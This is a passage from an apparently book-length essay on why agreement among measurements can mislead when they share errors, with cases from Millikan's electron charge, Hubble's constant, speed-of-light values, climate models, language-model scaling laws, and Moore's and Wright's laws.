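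Stegenga uses the spread of influenza as an example. In 2009 many clinicians believed that people caught it through close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it from patients they did not care for closely. Other experts thought that it could spread through the air. They cited mathematical models, experiments on animals and prisoners, and a case of one passenger infecting many others on a grounded aircraft. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. A British guideline of 2007 relied on the "balance of evidence" but did not explain how to weigh such different kinds of evidence. Stegenga argues that there was no agreed method for doing so, and that collecting another kind of evidence could make the disagreement worse.

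Researchers can use likelihood ratios to combine agreeing and dissenting results when they can estimate the probabilities. In the example with independent instruments, a failure to report the effect has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. Three reports and one failure therefore give a combined ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9, so one dissenting result removes most of the support the other three provided.

With the possible shared error, the same four results give a ratio of about 53, whereas complete agreement among the four gave just 3.3. The shared error would have made all four instruments report the effect, so the one failure shows that it did not occur. Without the shared error, three false reports are very unlikely, because each has a probability of 0.125. Dissent can therefore strengthen the case for an effect or greatly weaken it, depending on how the instruments' errors are related. Estimating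 each instrument's accuracy separately can't show which will happen, because the accuracies are the same in both cases.

Readers may also miss disagreement when people report only the results that fit. Stegenga suspects that philosophers see so much agreement in the history of science because they mostly study its successes. Suppose that ten independent instruments test for an effect, and someone reports only that three of them found it. Readers who think there were only three instruments will calculate a ratio of 27. But at least three of the ten will report the effect 62% of the time when it is unreal, and almost always when it is real, so the ratio is only about 1.6. To judge a convergence claim, readers therefore need to know which other measurements its author could have cited and what those measurements found.

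## Measurements that agreed because they shared an error

The faulty instruments in the previous section were hypothetical, but scientists have trusted wrong values for years because several real measurements agreed on them.

### The charge of the electron

Around 1910 the American physicist Robert Millikan measured e, the charge of the electron, by watching single drops of oil between two metal plates. A falling drop reaches a steady speed v₁ when the drag of the air balances its weight. Stokes's law gives the drag on a small sphere as 6πηrv, where η is the viscosity of air, r the radius and v the speed. Larger drops fall faster, so Millikan could work out the radius from v₁, and it is proportional to √(ηv₁). He then switched on an electric field F that pulled the drop upwards at a speed v₂. The electric force had to overcome both the weight and the drag, so the charge on the drop was

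q = 6πηr(v₁ + v₂)/F

The charges were all multiples of one smallest charge, e. Each was calculated from the viscosity of air, η, and the drop's radius, r. Because r is itself proportional to √η, the calculated charge is proportional to η^1.5. A viscosity 1% too low therefore makes every charge about 1.5% too low, so thousands of drops could agree on the same wrong value of e.

Millikan (1910) wrote that only the measurement of the viscosity of air limited his accuracy. His 1913 paper *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* argues that the results from different drops agreed so well that any appreciable error had to be in the constants of the formula. He had spent three years remeasuring those constants. He published a value of 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs for the elementary charge, with an uncertainty of 0.2%. The modern value is 1.602, so his was 0.64% too low, more than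 three times the stated uncertainty. The American Institute of Physics attributes most of the error to a plausible but wrong figure for the viscosity. A viscosity about 0.4% too low would account for all of it.

The error spread to other constants. Mohr and Taylor, in *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants*, explain that the best value of one constant usually depends on a chain of measurements of seemingly unrelated things. Avogadro's number is the charge of a mole of electrons, which chemists knew from electrolysis, divided by e, so Millikan's low e made it 0.64% too high. Experiments in which light knocks electrons out of a metal give the ratio of Planck's constant to e, so the low e made Planck's constant too low. Physicists also used Avogadro's number to calculate the spacing of atoms in crystals, and used the crystals to measure X-ray wavelengths. Anyone who calculated e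 from these constants would have found Millikan's value again.

In the 1920s physicists learned to measure X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings, plates with fine lines whose spacing they could measure directly. With those wavelengths they could find the spacing of atoms in a crystal, calculate Avogadro's number from that spacing and the crystal's density, and obtain e without using the viscosity of air. The table gives some of the values from SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

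| Year | Experimenter | Method | Value | Stated uncertainty | Error, as a multiple of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | −3.4 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | −4.3 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | −0.7 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | +0.9 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.00017 | +0.7 |
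| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | −6.4 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops, with a new viscosity | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | +1.3 |

In a well-known story about these measurements, the physicist Richard Feynman said that each new value was a little higher than the last, because physicists looked hard for mistakes when their results were far above Millikan's and less hard when they were close. SciPython notes that he gave no source. It finds only two experiments by other methods that seem to have stayed near Millikan's value, and the uncertainty of one was wide enough to include the modern value. Wadlund's result is suspiciously close to Millikan's, but three years later the X-ray measurements had reached the modern value. That looks more like a quick correction by a new method than the slow drift Feynman described.

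### Hubble's constant

Under Hubble's law, a distant galaxy recedes at a speed proportional to its distance, v = H₀d. In 1929 Edwin Hubble estimated the constant H₀ at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). Modern estimates are around 70. Georges Lemaître had obtained about 600 in 1927, but his distances relied on Hubble's earlier work, so the two estimates were not independent.

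The speeds were fairly easy to measure from the shift in the galaxies' light. For distances, astronomers used Cepheids, stars whose brightness rises and falls. The more slowly a Cepheid pulsates, the more light it gives off, so astronomers can calculate its distance from its period and apparent brightness. Hubble could see Cepheids only in the nearest galaxies. He used those galaxies to estimate how bright a galaxy's brightest stars usually are, then used such stars to estimate the distances of galaxies further out. An error in the estimated brightness of Cepheids therefore affected nearly all his distances.

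If every distance is too small by a factor k, the measured speeds are still proportional to the measured distances, but the constant is k times too large:

v = H₀d = (kH₀) · (d/k)

Measuring more galaxies would never reveal such an error. Hubble's errors were less uniform. He put the Large Magellanic Cloud at about two-thirds of its modern distance, the Andromeda galaxy at about a third, and galaxies in the Virgo cluster at about an eighth, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the linear relation survived. By 1931 Hubble and Milton Humason had extended it to galaxies receding at nearly 20,000 kilometres per second, about eighteen times the highest speed in the 1929 data. The relation also had a physical explanation. If space expands at the same rate everywhere, a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast.

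The constant conflicted with evidence from geology. If the galaxies had always moved at their present speeds, 1/H₀ would be the time since they were all together. For a constant of 500 that is about 2 billion years, but radioactive dating in the 1940s put the Earth's age at about 3 billion years. In 1952 Walter Baade reported that he could not find a type of faint star in Andromeda that his telescope should have shown at the accepted distance. He concluded that there were two kinds of Cepheid, which differ in brightness at the same period, and that astronomers had mixed them up. His correction roughly doubled the distances. Allan Sandage then found that some of Hubble's "brightest stars" were glowing clouds of gas, and in 1958 he estimated the constant at about 75.

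The form of a law can thus be right even when its constant is wrong by a factor of seven. Measurements that share a calibration can be good evidence for the form but are poor evidence for the constant until someone checks the calibration by another method.

### Uncertainties that were too small

Physicists state an uncertainty with each measurement, which is supposed to allow for errors they have not found. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements and recommended values of the constants to see whether the stated uncertainties had been large enough. They used a surprise index, which *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) defines as the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old result's standard deviation. If errors followed a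 normal distribution with the stated standard deviation, this share would be about 2%. Henrion and Fischhoff found rates between about 10% and 40%.

The recommended values for the electron's charge show how measurements can share an error even as they improve. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 1.5911 with an uncertainty of 0.0016. This was 0.7% too low, an error about seven times the stated uncertainty. DuMond and Cohen's 1951 value was only 0.02% too low, but that error was fourteen times their stated uncertainty.

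Errors have exceeded their stated uncertainty more often in forecasts than in measurements. Under a normal distribution, about 5% of errors should exceed two stated standard deviations. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a longer-tailed distribution that puts the share at about 25% when fitted to physical measurements and almost 50% when fitted to projections of population and energy use.

Measurements of the speed of light show how several experiments can all report the same wrong value with too little uncertainty. The modern value is 299,792.458 kilometres per second (Isaac 2022, *Escape from Zanzibar*).

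| Year | Experimenter | Value | Stated uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |

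The first four values are within 5 kilometres per second of one another, although their uncertainties range from 6 to 15. Birge combined the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of only 4. In 1957 he looked back at eight results by six investigators using four methods, and found that they had agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties implied. He thought it very unlikely that unrelated faults would have made all the results too low by about the same amount.

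His explanation was that a new apparatus has many faults, and an investigator looks for them until the result is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" Suppose the true value is 100 and the accepted value is 94. An apparatus has three faults, which add 9, add 4 and subtract 7, so it first reads 106. The investigator corrects the first fault and gets 97, then corrects the second and gets 93. This seems close enough to 94, so the investigator publishes it and never finds the third fault. Another laboratory with completely different equipment and faults could also stop near 94, and the two results would agree because the investigators expected the same value.

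Birge had contributed to that expectation himself. He had recommended 299,776 as early as 1934, partly on the basis of preliminary data from the 1935 experiment. He also calculated that experiment's uncertainty of 6, by separating the "good" observations from the "bad" ones. Using all the observations gives an uncertainty of 13.3, which puts the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations from the experiment's result.

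People measuring distances were the first to notice the discrepancy. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and their system worked better when they assumed a higher speed of light. Carl Aslakson then found that distances from an American radar system disagreed with ground surveys. After checking his equipment, he calculated which speed would remove the disagreement and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service separately obtained 299,792.3 km/s, though she used data from the same radar system.

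Physicists now sometimes guard against stopping early by hiding the result from themselves. In a measurement of the muon, a particle similar to the electron, someone outside the Fermilab team shifted the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further hidden shift. They learned the true result only after they had finished their corrections, so nobody could stop correcting when the result matched the value they expected. Isaac compares this method to turning a bias into random noise. The method doesn't remove faults that all six groups missed.

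### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists compare projections from dozens of models built at research centres around the world. These models are very large programs, and the centres seldom write one from scratch. In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same centre, or with the same atmospheric component, tended to fall into the same group. In 2013 Knutti, Masson and Andrew Gettelman found that most models in the next generation still closely resembled their predecessors and that some centres had exchanged code.

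Models with no code in common can still share assumptions. Most clouds are smaller than a global model's grid cells, so every modelling centre has to approximate them, often with methods from the same literature. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent ones. By the formula in the previous section, an average correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 between the models' errors is enough to produce that reduction.

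Observations have revealed some of the errors in climate models. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues compared models with the record of Arctic sea ice from 1953 to 2006. All the models correctly showed September ice declining, but their average rate was 2.5% per decade, while the observed rate was 7.8%. Natural variation probably explains part of the gap, and it is hard to tell how much of the rest came from shared code or assumptions.

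In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what scientists could conclude when climate models agree. Like Harris after her, she noted that agreement can support a prediction if at least one of the models is probably right about it. Past successes could give scientists a reason to think so, but models have few at long-range prediction. Scientists could also try to cover the full range of plausible models, but the existing set consists of whatever modelling centres happened to build. Parker also considered whether agreement should at least make scientists much more confident. It should if the models would probably have disagreed if the prediction were false, but their shared assumptions make that doubtful. She concluded that agreement alone did not justify much more confidence in an interesting prediction, although other evidence might.

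Elisabeth Lloyd, also a philosopher, has probably given the best reply. The climate models all include the fact that greenhouse gases trap heat, but they treat clouds, oceans and ice differently. When they all predict warming, this suggests that greenhouse gases cause it and that the result does not depend on any one of the other treatments. Laboratory work and observations of the atmosphere support the shared assumption independently of the models, so sharing it is not a weakness here. Scientists have also tested many of the models' other parts against separate observations.

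The record for global temperature supports Lloyd too. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 10 matched the warming that followed. That rose to 14 when they adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This gives the ensemble some of the past success that Parker asked for, at least on average global warming over a few decades. It gives much less reason to trust the models' agreement about local rainfall or how fast ice melts, where the approximations matter more.

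### Two laws for training language models

The amount of computation needed to train a language model, called compute or C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. With the same compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The best choice is the one with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

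*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that, for a given amount of training compute, C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. By early 2022, several companies had built models with 175 to 530 billion parameters but trained each on only about 300 billion tokens.

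Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached a different law, in which size and text should grow equally fast. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways:

| Method | Exponent | Reported 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths and find the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
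| Train many sizes at each of nine fixed levels of compute and fit a parabola to find the lowest loss | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Fit one formula for the loss to the final results of both sets of runs | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The third method used no new runs, and all three relied on the same laboratory's training set-up and assumed that the best size follows a power law. Their agreement showed that the result did not depend much on how the researchers fitted the curves, but it could not reveal an error in the runs. Similarly, agreement between AI capability measures built on the same benchmarks cannot reveal an error in those benchmarks.

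The researchers also ran a more severe test. Their law implied that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its compute. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Under Kaplan's law, Chinchilla should have done worse. However, the comparison involved only two large models, which also differed in some training details, and it could not show whether the exponent was 0.50 or 0.46.

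That difference matters more than it seems to. For Gopher's compute, the first method recommended 67 billion parameters and the third recommended 40 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart and repeated the third method. This method uses the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

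Here L is the loss, E is the part that training cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The best size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The original estimate of β was 0.285 and the new one was 0.366, which raises the exponent for size from 0.454 to 0.513.

The published range for the exponent was also about fifty times too narrow. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so such a narrow range would have required 2,500 times as many data points, or about 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors confirmed that the range was too narrow because the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The averaged value was so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. When the team repeated the fit on random samples of the data to estimate the uncertainty, the program stopped early every time and hardly moved from its starting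 values.

Rounding β to 0.28 made the published formula still worse, changing the term for text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original estimates implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The three results had therefore looked close enough to count as agreement even though one contained a serious mistake. The correction is convincing because it fits the data much better and the cause of the error is known. But even the corrected fit allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for the largest training runs considered.

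Researchers have explained the gap with Kaplan in several ways. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to Kaplan's use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. A model measured partway through a long run therefore performs worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point. Relying on these midway measurements makes training on less text look less effective than it is.

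*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an exponent close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size, and then corrected one choice at a time. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings for each model size lowered it to 0.52. The paper reached this value without lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which Hoffmann's explanation would require. All three faults had raised the exponent, although Birge had thought it unlikely that several faults would all push a result the same way.

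Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced the gap mainly to Kaplan's decision to leave out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can use. Kaplan and colleagues left them out partly because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". The choice matters most for small models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 6.4 million embedding parameters and 0.4 million others. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 80 million embedding parameters and 1,475 million others. From the smaller model to the larger, Kaplan's count grows 3,750-fold, but the total grows only 228-fold. Leaving out embedding parameters therefore makes size appear to increase much faster with compute than it does.

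Work from other laboratories mostly supports Chinchilla's law. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found about 20 tokens per parameter nearly optimal on a different dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 report, which also found that parameters and training tokens should grow roughly equally, and a DeepSeek paper that found the same but recommended fewer tokens per parameter for better text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested changes to the original analysis and concluded that its advice is robust to them.

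The exact formula is less secure. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that choices about training and curve fitting, which many of the papers do not fully report, can change the conclusions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work from March 2026 on systematic biases in the parabola fits used in Chinchilla's second method. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a rival that borrows Kaplan's way of combining size and data. Fitted to a full set of training runs, the two formulas had similar errors in the furthest extrapolation, at 2.46 and 2.32. Fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, Chinchilla's formula had an error of 9.82 and the rival had an error of 1.57.

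The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also has a narrow scope. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

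## What kind of law Moore's law is

Moore's law describes the history of a single industry, so nobody can rerun that history and change one setting at a time, as laboratories can with the training runs behind a scaling law. It is still the usual example of an exponential trend that lasted, and METR and Ray Wang compared their findings with it.

### Five points on a graph

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. He was then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. A simple chip cost about the same to make regardless of how many components it had, so adding more reduced the cost of each. But every added component was another place where a defect could ruin the chip.

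An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects produce a minimum. Suppose that each component has a 2% chance of being faulty, and that one fault ruins the chip. A chip with n components works with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the cost per working component is proportional to 1/(n · 0.98ⁿ). This cost is lowest at about 50 components. It is 21% higher with 25 components and 37% higher with 100. If engineers halve the fault rate, the number of components that minimizes the cost doubles to about 100, and the minimum cost per component halves.

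In 1965, Moore estimated that cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970. He wrote that it had been doubling roughly every year and saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. A line can be drawn through any two points, so three of the five could have failed to fit.

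Moore's paper also contained other evidence that pointed to a lower number. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, notes that Moore took his growth rate from existing chips, plus one under development, and simply presented them as the cheapest per component. But in Moore's cost curves, the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. That is a doubling every 15 or 16 months, which would have led to about 11,000 components in 1975.

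### The 1975 revision

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, tried to explain the growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the increase since 1959 into three factors. Because they multiply, their doublings add up:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | 100 | 6.6 |
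| Total | 64,000 | 16.0 |

The cleverness mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on insulation and connections. Moore thought little room remained for such savings. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, was already close to the greatest practical density, so he expected at most another factor of four from them. Larger chips and finer lines alone would still provide 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore suggested the rate might slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

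Moore could predict a slowdown because he knew what was producing the growth, although part of his reasoning turned out to be wrong. Mollick (2006) recounts that CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown therefore came almost at once instead of over five years, and chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast. But by the late 1970s the number of components per chip was doubling about every two years, as he had expected.

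Historians disagree about whether the 1965 forecast came true. Mollick calls it quite accurate. Tuomi objects that the chip Moore used for 1975 was a CCD that stored 16,384 bits, and that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then treated it as if it had 64,000. Intel stopped making the chip within months, so it was probably not the cheapest design per component. Still, 32,000 components would be only one doubling short of a forecast that covered more than ten. The forecast was good for the most complex chips, but Moore had made it about the chips with the lowest cost per component, and there is much less evidence that it was right about those.

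### Several claims under one name

Tuomi argues that Moore's law seems to have held for so long partly because people kept changing what it meant. In 1965 Moore described chips with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was describing the most complex chips available. In 1979 he called his curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted were ten to a thousand times below it. Mollick adds that by the early 1980s people took the curve to describe memory chips, which are easy to pack densely because they repeat one simple cell.

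Moore said that the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, came from a colleague at Intel who had combined Moore's two-year rule with the rise in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Other people applied the 18-month figure to the number of transistors, the power of whole computers or the price of computing. The choice of rate matters because, in ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, 102-fold if it doubles every 18 months and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

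Analysts can also choose how to date a chip. Memory chips with 16 kilobits first became available in 1976, but their shipments peaked in 1983. If the trend doubles every two years, moving a point by seven years has the same effect as changing its value by a factor of about 11.

Tuomi tested the law on Intel's microprocessors. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. He concluded that the common versions of the law had never been valid. But his figures can also be read more favorably to the law. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months.

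A doubling every two years is a fair summary of the three decades, but it would have predicted transistor counts poorly in several of those years. At that rate, growth from 1971 would have given 18 million transistors in 1997, but the Pentium II had about 7.5 million. Later processors caught up largely because Intel put cache memory, a small fast store, on the same chip as the processor. This raised the count for one Celeron processor from 7.5 million to 19 million in a couple of months.

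In 2026 The Indian Express described Moore's prediction as a doubling roughly every year and wrote that it had held up for more than 50 years. Starting from 50 components, fifty annual doublings would have put 56 quadrillion on a chip by 2015, millions of times more than any chip had. Mollick describes Moore's law as a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. A person who can switch to another version whenever one fails can't be shown wrong. The 1975 version deserves more credit, because Moore published the new rate before there were results to test it against.

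### A forecast that became a target

According to the Computer History Museum, Moore originally wanted his prediction to interest customers in more complex Fairchild chips, and the industry later adopted it as a guiding principle. *The real cost of sequencing*, which compares Moore's law with the falling cost of reading DNA, notes that chipmakers used the law to plan their research and development.

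A shared forecast is useful because no company makes a new generation of chips alone. A chipmaker needs new machines for printing circuits, purer materials and better design software, and its suppliers must start work on them years in advance. Each supplier's investment pays off only if the others are ready in time. If everyone expects the next generation in two years, each supplier can aim for that date, and a company that falls behind risks losing its customers to one that is on time. The industry set out these expectations in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, written by a worldwide group of experts. The 2001 edition covered the years to 2016 and assumed that Moore's law would continue, perhaps more slowly.

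Mollick describes the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies turned predictions into production goals and seemed to confirm the law by meeting them. Agreement between companies is therefore weaker evidence of a natural rate. If ten chipmakers all double their transistor counts on schedule, they don't provide ten independent confirmations, because they were all working to the same schedule. The physicists who stopped looking for faults once their result was near the accepted speed of light had a similar problem, but the chipmakers were changing the transistor counts themselves, not just the measurements of them.

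Tuomi denies that the law drove the industry. He attributes the growth to unusual economic conditions, in which demand hardly limited what chipmakers could sell. In the late 1960s, chipmakers struggled to find complex designs that enough customers wanted. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem because each design sold in large numbers. Microprocessors then let chipmakers sell one general-purpose design and leave much of the remaining design work to customers.

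The two explanations are compatible. Companies can coordinate around a target only if they can reach it and afford to try. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, so expecting lower costs was not enough to bring them about. The feedback probably does more to explain why chip progress was so regular than why it was possible at all.

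### More researchers for every doubling

If the schedule was fixed, something else had to vary, and one thing that did was the amount of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate hasn't changed, each researcher's productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

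If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level while productivity fell just as much, density would double every 36 years instead of every two. That figure is probably too high, since fewer researchers would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. But the calculation also assumes a steady two-year doubling, and if doublings took longer in some periods, as Tuomi's microprocessor data suggest, productivity fell even further.

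The cost of building a chip factory has also risen, doubling about every four years according to Rock's law, sometimes called Moore's second law. Over twenty years, that rate multiplies the cost by 32, while a two-year doubling multiplies the number of components on a chip by 1,024. The extra spending was worthwhile as long as chipmakers could sell enough of those components. A straight line on the plot of density therefore does not show that the effort behind it stayed constant.

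### Density, speed, power and cost

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so people could use "Moore's law" for all these improvements without much confusion. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster with the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to achieve this.

The power a switching transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers reduce every length and the voltage to 70% of their former values. C then falls to 70% and V² to 49% of their former values, while f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Each transistor uses 49% as much power and occupies 49% as much area, so power per unit area stays the same and the chip gets no hotter.

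This stopped working around 2005. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage becomes too large if engineers keep lowering the voltage needed to switch them on. With V fixed, the same shrinkage and increase in speed leave the power per transistor unchanged but double the power per unit area. Chipmakers therefore mostly stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's had risen from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6.2 gigahertz for short periods, but they would have passed 600 gigahertz at the old rate.

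Computers continued to improve because designers used the additional transistors to do more work in parallel. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, report that computing speed per dollar has also doubled roughly every two years. The cost of a single transistor is harder to track because manufacturers don't publish it. Some industry estimates show it levelling off after the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012, though Intel said its own was still falling.

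Density is still rising, but much more slowly than doubling every two years. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started volume production of its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. (These names no longer correspond to any length on the chip.) By TSMC's figures for a typical mix of circuits, its main 3-nanometre process was about 1.3 times as dense as the 5-nanometre one, and the 2-nanometre process is at least 1.15 times as dense as the main 3-nanometre one. Density therefore grew about 1.5-fold in five and a half years, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied it by 6.7. Logic circuits shrank more than this average, but the standard memory cell did not shrink at all between the 5-nanometre process and the main 3-nanometre one.

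What counts as a chip has also changed. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two pieces joined together. The number of transistors per product therefore grew 2.6-fold in two years, faster than Moore's law, but the number per piece of silicon grew only 1.3-fold.

### Wright's law

Moore's law relates progress to the passing of time, which nobody can speed up or slow down. An older rule relates it to production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aeroplane fell as a power of the total number built. He studied only fixed designs that became cheaper to manufacture, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, but others have applied his rule to whole technologies whose designs change. For comparison, researchers also use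 a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

Wright: cost = B · x^(−w)

Moore: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Here x is cumulative production, t is time, and B, w and m are constants that researchers fit separately for each rule and technology. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A common explanation is that people learn by doing.

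The two laws give the same costs if cumulative production grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) shrinks as e^(−wgt), so Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg. For example, if cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every three years, then cost falls by 7.2% a year under either law, and past costs can't show which law is right.

The two laws make different predictions when production growth speeds up or slows down. If production started doubling only every six years, Wright's law would imply that costs fall by 3.7% a year, while Moore's would still imply 7.2%. That makes Wright's law more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, provided that production does lower costs. The causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) mention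 this problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and also cite evidence against Wright's law. In some fields, costs continued to fall exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

Researchers can test how well such rules predict by fitting each rule to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each data series covered inflation-adjusted unit prices or costs, along with production, for 10 to 39 consecutive years.

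Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A rule combining the two fitted past data well but predicted very badly, as formulas with too many free parameters often do, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Differences between technologies mattered about ten times as much as differences between the rules. They also found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case, which explains why the two laws did almost equally well, and their database had too few exceptions to separate them.

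The forecasts were less accurate further into the future. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity in homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

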